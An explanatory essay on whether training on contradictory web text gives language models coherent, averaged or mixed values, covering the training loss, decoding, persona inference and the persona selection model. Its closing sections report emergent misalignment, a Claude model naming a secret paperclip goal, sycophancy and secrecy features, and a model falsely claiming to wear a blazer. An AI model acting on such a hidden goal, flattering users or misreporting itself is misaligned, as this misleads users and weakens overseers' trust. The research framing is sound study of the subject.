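# Does pretraining on contradictory and low-quality text give a language model incoherent or averaged values?

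## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on more writing than any person could read, including web pages, books, news articles, forum threads and computer code. They then turn it into an assistant that gives advice and increasingly acts on people's behalf. The people who wrote the training text disagree about right and wrong, and much of what they wrote is careless, false or abusive. Researchers want to know what values, if any, the model learns from such text.

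Medical testing on animals is a convenient example because Americans are split almost evenly on whether it is morally acceptable, according to a May 2026 poll presented in Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*. In the poll, 48% call the practice morally wrong and 45% call it acceptable. These figures appear in *Public Opinion Reaches a Tipping Point on Animal Testing*, a statement by NAVS, a group that campaigns against animal experiments. The web contains the same disagreement. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025), a survey of contradictions in the data that language software learns from, uses a related claim, that animals should have lawful rights, as an example of a topic on which people express opposing stances. If a model learns from many pages that condemn animal testing and many that defend it, what values could it end up with?

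### How developers make a model

Pretraining is the first phase of training and uses the vast majority of the data. The model receives the beginning of a document and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Nothing in this procedure checks whether the document is true or decent. The model can still learn much more than grammar this way. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that continuing a worked multiplication accurately depends on the rules of multiplication, and continuing a forum argument accurately depends on what the people arguing believe and want.

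A base model is a model after pretraining and before any later training. It tends to continue the kind of text it is given, whether that is the first half of an animal-rights leaflet or of a laboratory's ethics statement. At each step it outputs probabilities for the next token, and a program usually draws the token at random from them. The same question can therefore get different answers on different draws.

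Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model on demonstrations of good replies or on judgements about which of two replies is better, or they reward it for succeeding at tasks.

A persona is a character or type of author, with its own beliefs and values, that a model can write as. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. The speaker may write formally at work and casually to friends, but the values have to stay the same, so that persona and situation together predict behaviour. A persona is distinct from the program that produces it. Anthropic's post *The persona selection model* compares personas to Hamlet, whose goals and beliefs people can sensibly discuss although he is not real.

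### Four candidate outcomes

Suppose half the authors in the training text condemn animal testing and half defend it. A model could learn at least four things from this text.

A language model could have one coherent set of values. Its answers on animal testing would then consistently support the same side, and they would fit with its answers on fur, farming and drug safety.

A language model could have averaged values, meaning a single compromise between opposed positions. Such a model might answer that animal testing is mildly wrong, even if no author in the training text thought so. Some people in the industry treat an average as the goal. Fortune (2025) reports an interview in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke of reflecting a "weighted average of humanity's moral view". He also described the base model as reflecting "the collective of humanity, good and bad", which differs from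 an average because the members of a collective can go on disagreeing.

The model could have a mixture, which is a distribution over several distinct value systems, and express one at a time. Any single answer would then either condemn or defend animal testing outright. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account of this type, in which the model learns many personas during pretraining, each with some probability of appearing, and developers later select one of these, the assistant, and refine it in post-training. Writers do not always distinguish mixtures from averages. Minder and colleagues call the finished assistant an "interpolation of voices", which would be an average, but elsewhere worry about a "patchwork" of existing behaviours, which would keep its pieces distinct.

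A model could instead have noise-fitted artifacts, which are response patterns learned from accidents of the training text and not from any author's values. For example, if multiple-choice pages in the training text put the right answer first more often than chance, a model could learn to favor the first option. It could then do so even on moral questions, although no author of those pages believed that the first option is morally better.

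These outcomes differ in what they predict when a researcher puts the question about animal testing to a model again and again.

| Outcome | Same wording, many draws | Different wordings | Different contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coherent set of values | Nearly always the same answer | The same answer | The answer changes only when the context adds a relevant reason, such as a deadly disease |
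| Averaged values | Nearly always the same compromise | The same compromise | Little movement towards either camp, whoever seems to be speaking |
| Mixture | Some answers condemn, others defend, few fall in between | The shares shift when the wording is typical of one camp | The shares shift strongly towards the camp that the context suggests |
| Noise-fitted artifacts | Steady or scattered | The answer flips after changes that carry no moral meaning | Shifts that match no group of authors |

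If researchers score "wrong" as 1 and "acceptable" as 0, a model that condemns and defends an act equally often has a mean score of 0.5, as does a model that gives the halfway answer every time. To tell the two apart, researchers have to look at the spread of individual answers as well as the mean. Forcing a yes or no makes the models harder to distinguish, because one with a compromise position may then also split its answers evenly.

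Correlations between answers to different questions reveal a mixture of personas. For example, a model might have two equally weighted personas, one that condemns both animal testing and fur and one that accepts both. If the model keeps the same persona for both questions, it condemns both half the time and accepts both the other half. A model that chose each answer independently, with even odds, would condemn both only a quarter of the time, although its answers to either question alone would be split the same way.

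Giving the same answer repeatedly is also weak evidence of coherent values. A model that tends to choose the first option will give the same answer each time the question is repeated, but its answer will change if the options are swapped.

One model can show all four outcomes at once. Pew Research Center (2026) found in a survey of 25 countries that nine in ten Americans call extramarital affairs morally wrong, so American text on that subject probably contains little disagreement to average or mix. The same model might hold a mixture of views on animal testing, respond to another controversy with a compromise that post-training imposed, and produce artifacts for comparisons that hardly any author has written about. The categories can also overlap, since an average can be coherent. The question is therefore which outcome dominates, on which topics, and after which stage of training.

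### Values, choices and transitivity

"Values" here means stable patterns in what a model chooses, recommends or condemns. The word implies nothing about inner experience.

Researchers mostly measure these patterns through choices. A model that has read a million statements of principle can reproduce any of them, and a statement such as "animal suffering matters" rules out very little. When the model must choose between two options, it has to favor one value over another. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) therefore separates a model's stated preferences, the general principles it reports, from its revealed preferences, which a researcher infers from its decisions in concrete scenarios. The idea comes from economics, where Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference in terms of choice and drop all reference to mental states. Economists have largely not gone that far,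 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), but the proposal suits language models fairly well because there is so little agreement about what their internal states are.

In a pairwise choice, the model is given two options and must pick one. Suppose a research fund can test a new drug on mice, test it directly on human volunteers, or run no trial. If the model picks mice over volunteers and volunteers over no trial, transitivity requires it to pick mice over no trial. If it picks no trial instead, its preferences form a cycle and none of the three options is best.

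The standard argument that circular preferences are a defect is that they can lose a person money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for each swap to a preferred stamp. The collector starts with A and pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, ending up with the original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can then repeat the trades. Philosophers still dispute whether rational preferences must always be transitive, and people's preferences sometimes are not.

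A circle does not have to come from confused authors. Consider three people with views on the drug, each of whom has a perfectly transitive ranking:

- a researcher who ranks mice first, then volunteers, then no trial;
- an animal-rights campaigner who ranks volunteers first, then no trial, then mice;
- a cautious patient who ranks no trial first, then mice, then volunteers.

In a majority vote among the three people, mice beat volunteers, volunteers beat no trial, and no trial beats mice, each by two to one. The group's ranking is circular even though each person's ranking is coherent, a result known as Condorcet's paradox. Intransitive choices in a model could therefore reflect noise or the pooled views of sensible people who disagree.

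Forced choice has its own drawback, because it always yields an answer, even when there is no preference to find. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, but a model made to choose will name one of them.

### What "contradictory and low-quality" covers

The phrase lumps together several kinds of text that have little in common apart from the fact that somebody might want to remove them.

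Sincere moral disagreement is probably the most important kind of contradiction for a model's values, and it would be a mistake to call it low-quality. It often has more than two sides. In a separate analysis, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 34% of Americans call doctor-assisted death morally acceptable, 35% call it wrong and 29% say it is not a moral issue. Opinion also varies by place. In the 25-country survey, 89% of Indonesians but only 29% of Americans condemned gambling, so the balance of opinion in training data depends on whose writing the developers collected. Real training text does contain opposing political views. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled 473,837 documents from Dolma 3, an openly available pretraining collection, and used a classifier that marked 3.84% as left-leaning, 2.17% as right-leaning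 and the rest as neutral.

Error is another matter, and it comes in more than one form. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to separate them. Their subject is people who label data for machine learning, so the step to web text is an inference, but the distinctions carry over well. They write the answer that person i gives about item j on occasion t as

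Y = μ + β + ρ + σ

where μ is the true answer, β is error due to the difficulty or ambiguity of the item, ρ is the stable tendency of the person, and σ is a slip on that occasion. Somebody who marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true one day and false the next, through tiredness, has made a slip. That is random error, which nobody can predict from the question or the source. Somebody who marks a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false every time has a stable tendency. For value-laden tasks, such as deciding what counts as hate speech, Chew and colleagues allow μ itself to differ from person to person. At that point the variation is no longer error.

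*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences between model replies, a kind of data developers use in post-training. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure labelling error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Both proportions may be quite different on the open web.

Consistent falsehoods on the web correspond to the stable tendency. If every page of a site says that animals feel no pain, the site's errors are predictable, and a model can learn the rule behind them. Such a claim also matters for values, because a false belief about pain can support a moral position on animal experiments.

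Toxic text is abusive or harmful, but it can still be coherent. A hateful essay can be fluent and well organised, and can express its author's values clearly and consistently. Minder and colleagues scored a 500-billion-token sample of Dolma 3 with a classifier that rates text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). Documents rated 3 or above made up 5.5% of the tokens.

Spam and junk (keyword lists, broken pages, filler written for search engines) express hardly any values. If they affect a model's moral choices, they probably do so through artifacts or by taking the place of better text.

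We have no reason to expect all of these to have the same effect. Random slips contain no rule to learn beyond their frequency, so they might cancel out in a large enough collection. A consistent doctrine or hatred does contain a rule, which a model could learn as the outlook of one type of author without applying it much elsewhere. Sincere disagreement could produce a mixture of values or an average of them. These expectations come from the structure of the text, and each needs testing.

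### What depends on the answer

If a model contains a mixture of personas, a prompt or a little further training can move it from one to another. Good behaviour in a safety test is then evidence about the persona the test elicited, and a user who writes differently may get a different one.

Averaged values are harder to dislodge but raise a problem of fairness. Calling animal testing "mildly wrong" satisfies neither the 48% of Americans who condemn it nor the 45% who accept it. The average also depends on how much each opinion counts. In pretraining, that depends largely on who writes a lot and whose pages the developers kept, and nobody chose these factors as a fair way to count moral opinions.

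Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar argue in *Incoherent Values?* (2026) that an autonomous agent can be trusted only if its values are both reasonable and coherent, so that its choice in one situation is some guide to its choice in a related one. Researchers disagree about whether current models meet that standard. Some think stable values emerge with scale, and others think a model is a text generator with no underlying values. Coherence matters most in models that act on their own, because developers cannot test every situation in advance. If a model's choices are incoherent, even a perfect record on a thousand test questions is little help in predicting its next choice.

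## What next-token training does with conflicting statements

Web text contradicts itself on facts as well as morals. Liu and Roth cite a study in which Google searches for 25% of unambiguous factual questions returned conflicting evidence. Pretraining has no step for settling such conflicts and only rewards good predictions of the next token, so what a model learns from two opposed statements depends on which predictions score best. An ideal model would predict a mixture of the opposed statements rather than an average of them, though real models only approximate this.

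### The loss and its minimum

At every position in the training text, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of 3 bits. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives this cross-entropy loss as the one that developers use for pretraining.

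Suppose that a context c, such as a particular question, occurs many times in the text with different continuations. Let p(x|c) be the share of those occurrences in which token x comes next, and let q(x|c) be the probability that the model gives to x. The average loss in this context is

L(c) = −Σₓ p(x|c) log q(x|c)

which splits into two parts:

L(c) = −Σₓ p(x|c) log p(x|c) + Σₓ p(x|c) log [p(x|c) / q(x|c)]

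The first part is the entropy of the text, which no change to the model can reduce. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and equals zero only when q matches p for every token. The loss is therefore smallest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) notes that statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule.

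Those frequencies come from many sources. If p(s|c) is the share of the occurrences of c that source s wrote, and p(x|s,c) is how often that source continues with x, then the best possible model has

q(x|c) = Σₛ p(s|c) p(x|s,c)

This is a weighted sum of probabilities, not opinions. Each source's continuation stays in the distribution unchanged, and the other sources affect only its weight. The weights are based on the number of pieces of text, not the number of authors.

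### Mean, mixture and mode

Suppose many authors in the training text rate, from 0 to 10, how acceptable it is to test drugs on animals, and 60% of them write 1 while the other 40% write 9.

In the first case, developers train a program to output a single number that minimises the average squared distance to the authors' ratings. If it outputs a, its average loss is 0.6(a − 1)² + 0.4(a − 9)². The loss is smallest at the mean, 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.2, even though no author holds that view. The loss there is 15.4, compared with 25.6 for an output of 1 and 38.4 for an output of 9.

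Bishop (1994), in *Mixture density networks*, described the general problem that the average of several correct answers may not be correct. A robot arm may be able to reach a cup by passing to the left or right of a bottle, but the average of the two paths runs into the bottle. To solve this, Bishop proposed a neural network that outputs a whole probability distribution.

A language model outputs a distribution already. The tokens 1, 4 and 9 are separate entries in its vocabulary, and nothing in the cross-entropy formula refers to the distance between them, so an answer of 4 earns no credit for lying between the two camps. A model that gave 4 a probability of 0.8, and gave 1 and 9 a probability of 0.1 each, would lose 3.32 bits per rating. An even split between 1 and 9 would cost 1 bit. The minimum comes from giving 1 a probability of 0.6 and 9 a probability of 0.4:

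−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.97 bits

If a program then draws tokens at random from these probabilities, 60% of the answers are 1 and 40% are 9. The mean of a long series of answers is still 4.2, even though no single answer falls between 1 and 9.

This ambiguity appears in real tests of political opinion. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gave eight assistant models the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test in hundreds of variations of wording, language and format. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored close to the political centre, but its most likely answer was "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on nearly 80% of the statements. These strong answers pointed in each political direction equally often, so they cancelled out. The researchers think that the model was barely responding to the content of the statements, so its answers probably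 represent neither an average nor a mixture of real political views. When they told the much larger Gemma 3 27B to answer as a centrist, it did choose milder options, and its share of strong answers fell from about 60% to between 21% and 26%.

### What it is worth to identify the author

No model given only the question can get below 0.97 bits per rating. Each author in the example is perfectly predictable, so all of this loss comes from not knowing which author is writing. If the page begins with the name of a campaign group whose members all write 1, the model can put all its probability on 1 and have zero loss. Weaker cues also help. If 95% of the authors who use the word "vivisection" write 1, the smallest possible loss after that word is 0.29 bits.

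The saving grows with the length of the document. If each author rates ten practices and the two camps give opposite ratings on all ten, a model that treats the ratings as unrelated has a loss of 0.97 bits on each, or 9.7 bits in total. A model that infers the camp from the first rating has a loss of 0.97 bits on that rating and none on the rest. Training therefore favors models that distinguish types of author and track which type is writing, which amounts to Bayesian inference about the author.

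Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) point out in *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* that when the training text gives conflicting answers to a question, such as whether to donate blood, pretraining raises the probability of all of them without selecting or reconciling any. They add that pretraining typically takes no account of where or when a text appeared, so the model may give one of the answers at random or give the most frequent one. That is a fair description of what happens when a question comes without context. It is too pessimistic about questions that come with a letterhead, a date or a recognisable style, because a model that ignores such cues predicts its training text less well.

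### How decoding changes the apparent values

After the model produces its probabilities, a program uses them to pick a token. This step, called decoding, can make a mixture of conflicting views look like a settled opinion.

Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token. In the example it gives 1 every time, which is the mode, or commonest answer. The 40% who write 9 vanish from the output, although the model still gives their answer a probability of 0.4. Sampling draws tokens according to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature adjusts how closely it follows them. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For the two ratings it gives:

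| Temperature | Answers of 1 | Answers of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 55% | 45% |

Sampling reproduces the shares in the text only at a temperature of 1. As Jo notes, changing the temperature doesn't change which answer is most likely, so a model that wrongly favored 9 would favor it at every setting.

According to Jurafsky and Martin, developers avoid greedy decoding because the text is generic and repetitive. It is useful for tests because the same prompt always produces the same answer, but a small rewording can change that answer. If a rewording moves the probability of answering 1 from 0.6 to 0.49, and of answering 9 from 0.4 to 0.51, the share of each among sampled answers shifts by eleven percentage points, while the greedy answer changes from 1 to 9. Debevc and colleagues found this trade-off when they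 varied the temperature. At low temperatures, answers to any one prompt varied less, but small changes to the prompt made more difference, and the total variation stayed roughly the same. The pattern was much clearer in the Qwen 3 models than in the Gemma 3 models, whose results changed little with temperature.

Temperature also affects how closely models match people on moral questions. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum whose members judge whether the poster behaved acceptably. They asked ten models about each dilemma once per human judgement, and the models' verdicts matched the human split better at a temperature of 1 than at 0. Even at 1, the models came close to the human split only where people largely agreed. On the most divisive dilemmas, the GPT models' share of "acceptable" verdicts differed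 from the human share by 34 percentage points on average, and the models often gave the same verdict almost every time.

Decoding cannot explain that remaining gap, because sampling at a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The models were assistants, so post-training is a plausible cause. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that base models fit human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. Tests of assistants are therefore poor evidence about the effects of pretraining alone.

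### Where real models depart from the ideal

Base models offer a fairer test. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had three base models and their post-trained counterparts answer 59 economic questions from Pew Research Center as if they were survey respondents. The models answered in free text, and another model sorted their answers into the survey's four options. In every comparison, the base models' answers were distributed more like those of real Americans than the post-trained models' answers were.

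The base models' answer distributions still differed from those of the real respondents. Total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, averaged between 0.25 and 0.27 for the base models, about the same as the 0.27 for a blind guess of 25% for each option. The base models did clearly better on Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far along the scale the probability has to move. They averaged 0.42 to 0.46, against 0.58 for the blind guess. Their answers tended to fall in the right region of the scale but in the wrong proportions. When the prompt specified the respondent's party, ideology, income or religion, the base models reproduced the differences between groups at about 70% of their real size.

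Part of the explanation may be that most passages longer than a few words occur only once, whereas the derivation above assumed that a context recurs often enough for its continuations to have stable frequencies. A model therefore has to estimate probabilities from similar passages. If it relies more on similarity of topic than on similarity of author, it will combine the views of camps that an ideal model would keep separate.

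Imperfect training can also make a model depart from the frequencies in its data. Jo trained a small assistant model, Llama 3.2 1B, directly on the distribution of Americans' answers to opinion questions, using cross-entropy loss. On questions held back from training, the mean Wasserstein distance from the human answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13, so the same loss can train a model to reproduce disagreement on new questions. But the distance was still 0.12 on the questions used in training. Results were worse for open-ended questions from the game show *Family Feud*, where training reduced the total variation distance on unseen questions by only 0.07, to 0.67 on a scale where 1 means no overlap. Some departures from the frequencies are useful. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) observes that models trained on contradictory answers tend to prefer the correct one.

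Limited capacity could bring averaging back. A typical language model summarises the context as one vector, a list of numbers, and scores each token by how well the token's own vector lines up with it. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proved that if these vectors have too few dimensions, there is at least one context in which the model cannot match the true distribution. Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, showed that adding dimensions does not always solve the problem. In one of their examples, a jester has to choose between bowing to a woman and a king. GPT-2 gave "king" a probability of 0.70 and "woman" only 0.05, while "queen", which was not one of the choices, got 0.15. The midpoint between the vectors for "king" and "woman" is close to the midpoint between those for "queen" and "man", so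 it is hard to raise the probabilities of the first pair without raising those of the second.

The same geometry could affect ratings. If the vector for 5 lay exactly halfway between those for 1 and 9, the score for 5 would be the mean of their scores. A model that kept the 60 to 40 ratio between the two camps would then have to answer 5 about a third of the time. The architecture would cause this compromise even though the loss penalizes it. Chang and McCallum studied words, not moral ratings, and the vectors for numbers may not line up this way, so it is unclear how much this matters for values.

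Finally, some authors are moderate. Suppose that 50% of authors write 1, 30% write 9 and 20% write 5. The mean is again 4.2, but an ideal next-token model now answers 5 a fifth of the time, because a fifth of the authors do. Much writing on controversial subjects also reports both sides without choosing between them. A hedged answer from a base model may therefore copy a hedging author, so it is not enough to show that training averaged the extremes.

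### Conflicting facts stored in one model

Researchers can study what happens to two incompatible statements inside a model as well as in its output. For *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) invented 2,000 people and wrote a short biography of each. They gave 1,000 of these people a second biography that named a different university or employer. Niels Cavalli, for example, studies at the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and at the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. The researchers continued pretraining GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 1B, OPT 2.7B and Qwen3 4B on these texts. They also trained a comparison version of each model on biographies of the same people, without the contradictory ones.

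An ideal model would give each of the two competing answers a probability of 0.5. The average probabilities were 0.43 and 0.41 in GPT-2 XL, 0.40 and 0.40 in Llama, 0.34 and 0.35 in OPT, and 0.37 and 0.37 in Qwen. The shortfall is probably due more to imperfect learning than to the conflict, since the comparison versions gave a probability of only 0.60 to 0.66 to the single answer they had learned. For 49% of the people in GPT-2 XL, and 65% to 69% in the other models, each of the two answers was the most likely under at least one of five wordings of the prompt.

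The researchers used the logit lens to find where the conflict appears. This technique converts the model's internal state after each layer into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. In both versions of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, predictions grew steadily more certain until about layer 40. After that, the comparison version's predictions kept growing more certain, while predictions from the version with contradictory biographies became less certain as probability moved to the competing answer. In the other three models too, the conflict appeared only in the last few layers.

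The logit lens shows where the probabilities change but not which components cause the answer, so the researchers also used activation patching. They ran the model on the prompt about Cavalli but replaced one component's output with what that component had produced for another person, whose only biography named the competing university. If the answer flips, the component helps to determine it. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another. Replacing the output of a single attention layer flipped 24% of answers in GPT-2 XL and between 63% and 73% in the other models. The most effective layers were all near the end of the network. Each attention layer consists of smaller units called heads, and patching 30 heads chosen for each case flipped 77% of answers in GPT-2 XL and 98% or more in OPT and Qwen.

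Pham and colleagues also looked for a single set of heads that settles conflicts in general. Patching the heads that mattered for at least half of the invented people flipped far fewer answers, between 5% and 52%. The researchers suggest that separate circuits retrieve the competing facts and that the answer depends on which circuit the prompt activates more strongly. Their search was fairly coarse and left out the layers between the attention layers, which earlier work has linked to the recall of facts.

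Answers about real people and events were harder to change. In OPT, patching the best layer from the comparison version changed 67% of answers about invented people but only 30% of answers about real subjects. Real facts appear in the original pretraining text in ways the researchers could not control. For real subjects, fewer heads supported just one of the two answers. The invented conflicts were unusually tidy because each model trained on the biographies 20 or 40 times.

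These results show that a model trained on two incompatible statements can retain both, without merging them or losing one. By inference, a model might also retain opposed judgements about animal testing. But "mildly wrong" lies between "wrong" and "acceptable", whereas nothing lies halfway between the University of Ukopnwm and the University of Ohfgrgr. The experiment therefore cannot show that models would avoid a compromise when one is available to learn.

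The biographies also carried no information about their authors, so nothing linked the version of Cavalli's education that a model recalled to the version it recalled of another person's career. A mixture of value systems needs such links. Without them, a model could store both answers to each question and still combine them in ways that no author would.

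## How a model infers whose values a text expresses

Most real text, unlike the invented biographies, contains clues about who wrote it. A model that uses these clues well can estimate which value system a page expresses, and so can keep opposed value systems separate.

### Updating on clues

Suppose again that 60% of authors rate the acceptability of testing drugs on animals at 1 out of 10, and the other 40% rate it at 9. Call them group A and group B. The phrase "animal model", which laboratory scientists use, appears on 1% of group A's pages and 9% of group B's. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, multiplies each group's share by the probability that its pages contain the phrase, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Once the phrase appears, group B's weight is

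(0.4 × 0.09) / (0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.01) = 0.036 / 0.042 ≈ 0.86

and group A's weight falls from 0.6 to 0.14. An ideal model would now give a rating of 9 a probability of 0.86 and a rating of 1 a probability of 0.14. A rating of 5 is no more likely than before.

The update is easier to calculate with odds. The odds of group B against group A start at 2 to 3, and a phrase that B is nine times as likely to use as A multiplies them by nine, to 6 to 1. A second, independent phrase of the same strength would raise them to 54 to 1. Ten weaker independent clues, each only twice as likely in text from B as in text from A, would raise the starting odds to about 683 to 1.

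Assistant models can pick up clues this weak. The experiments in *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* placed a list of nonsensical, harmless questions in a model's context, each with a binary answer. Only the answers varied, depending on the persona that had supposedly given them. The models then answered safety questions in line with that persona, although the two sets of questions were unrelated in meaning.

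Opinions are also clues, including those the model has just generated. Suppose the groups are less uniform, so that on each of several practices, such as animal testing and fur farming, 90% of group B and 10% of group A approve. A model that starts a page with no clues approves of the first practice with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. If it approves, that opinion becomes part of the context and raises group B's weight to 0.86, so the probability of approving the next practice is 0.79. Over many pages, two opinions on the same page agree 82% of the time, while two from separate pages agree only 51% of the time, barely better than chance.

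A model like this would seem principled within a single conversation, but its values would seem arbitrary to someone comparing several conversations. Real networks do not explicitly apply Bayes' rule, so researchers have had to test whether training produces anything similar.

### Experiments with known authors

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, even statements that contradict each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, every article written by a single author and none labeled with its author, and trained a small neural network to continue them.

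Of the articles the network then generated, 31% fitted a type A author, 33% fitted type B and 36% fitted only type O. A simple classifier, given the network's internal state partway through an article, identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from its average internal state for type A articles, it produced type A text 89% of the time and type O text otherwise.

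The network had learned a mixture of author types and could infer which type was writing. It had also learned type O, the self-contradicting authors, and produced text like theirs about as often as it appeared in the data. This suggests that a base model that predicts web text perfectly should still produce some incoherent pages, because some people write them.

Andreas argues that we should not expect such a model, as a whole, to hold beliefs, since beliefs exist only for the authors it simulates. The pseudonymous writer janus had made a similar distinction in the essay *Simulators* (2022), between a trained model and the characters that appear in its output. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, used the game of twenty questions as an example. A person playing the game picks an object at the start, but a language model need not. If the user asks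 it to reveal the object several times from the same point in the game, it may name a different one each time, all consistent with its earlier answers.

Product reviews are a real example close to Andreas's encyclopedia, because reviewers disagree with each other but usually agree with themselves. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One of the network's units came to indicate with 92% accuracy whether a review was favorable, and fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write praise or complaints.

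Larger models of the time were less reliable over longer passages. In one of Andreas's samples, a narrator says they had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and a version of GPT-3 adds that she had always made it for them as a child. No sane author believes both, so this is a failure of inference rather than a faithful copy of a confused writer.

### Truthfulness as a persona

Authors who agree on one subject often agree on others. A model that learns which views tend to go together can predict what an author thinks about a subject the author hasn't written about. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models distinguish truth from falsehood by grouping sources similarly. Reliable sources share features such as a formal style, so a model can treat them as one truthful persona.

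They tested the idea on Alpaca, an early assistant model, using questions that invite common misconceptions. A classifier that saw only the model's internal state after the question, before any answer, predicted whether the answer would be truthful. Its F1 score, which balances misses against false alarms, was about 65%, slightly better than guessing. They then trained Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on unrelated ones, and truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers cut them to 10%, while training on ordinary trivia questions did not help. On a second set of misconceptions, human judges found a much smaller gain, from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

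The groupings are easier to study in a synthetic world. Joshi and colleagues invented agents who write arithmetic equations with made-up operators. Each operator has a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. In one version of the training data, two agents nearly always used the true meaning of all four operators and a third nearly always used the false one. In the other, each agent was truthful about only two operators, with little overlap between their pairs. Four more agents appeared with only three of the operators, and the researchers tested how the model continued these agents' equations with the fourth.

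When the training data contained a consistently truthful group, the model extended both the most truthful newcomer's accuracy and the least truthful newcomer's errors to the unseen fourth operator. Without such a group, the results showed no clear pattern. The model even gave false answers for the most truthful newcomer, because the most similar agent in the training data was wrong about that operator.

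If values work the same way, a persona can be only as coherent as the group of people it imitates, because its coherence depends on correlations in the training text. People who condemn animal testing probably also tend to condemn fur farming, so a model can learn a persona that condemns both. If two opinions are unrelated among authors, the text gives a model no basis for connecting them, even if a philosopher would.

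Classifiers could read the true answer from the arithmetic model's internal state at least 92% of the time and the false answer at least 79% of the time, whichever agent was supposed to be writing. Accuracy was below 48% for the answers to an unrelated operation, which served as a control. The model apparently computed both answers and then selected the one that matched the agent, much as the models trained on contradictory biographies kept both universities.

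Every equation in this experiment began with a label for its agent, whereas web pages in real pretraining data often don't identify their author. Joshi and colleagues also do not know which features identify the truthful persona in Alpaca. If the main feature is formal style, a formally written falsehood would count as truthful.

### The persona selection model

According to Anthropic's persona selection model, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, including fictional ones and AI systems, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant.

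Post-training is then another round of Bayesian updating. Each example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is, so training on a reply raises the weight of characters who would give it. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault such as insecure code causes bad behaviour in general. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) traced this effect to an internal feature for a misaligned persona. Post-training still produces a distribution over characters, so on this account the Assistant need not be one coherent character in every conversation.

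Some of the behavioural evidence is human habits that nobody would have trained into an assistant deliberately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why humans crave sugar. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. In another test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model named making paperclips as the goal, a stock example in stories about dangerous AI. Anthropic considers it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that goal.

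Evidence from inside models also suggests that assistants reuse what they learned about people in pretraining. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, each active only occasionally. Features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm respond to people who show those traits in pretraining text. When researchers artificially activate the same features in an assistant, it shows the traits too. Autoencoders trained on a base model also usually work on its post-trained version. Anthropic cautions that features inherited from human text may simply be easier for people to interpret, which would lead researchers to overestimate how much assistants reuse them.

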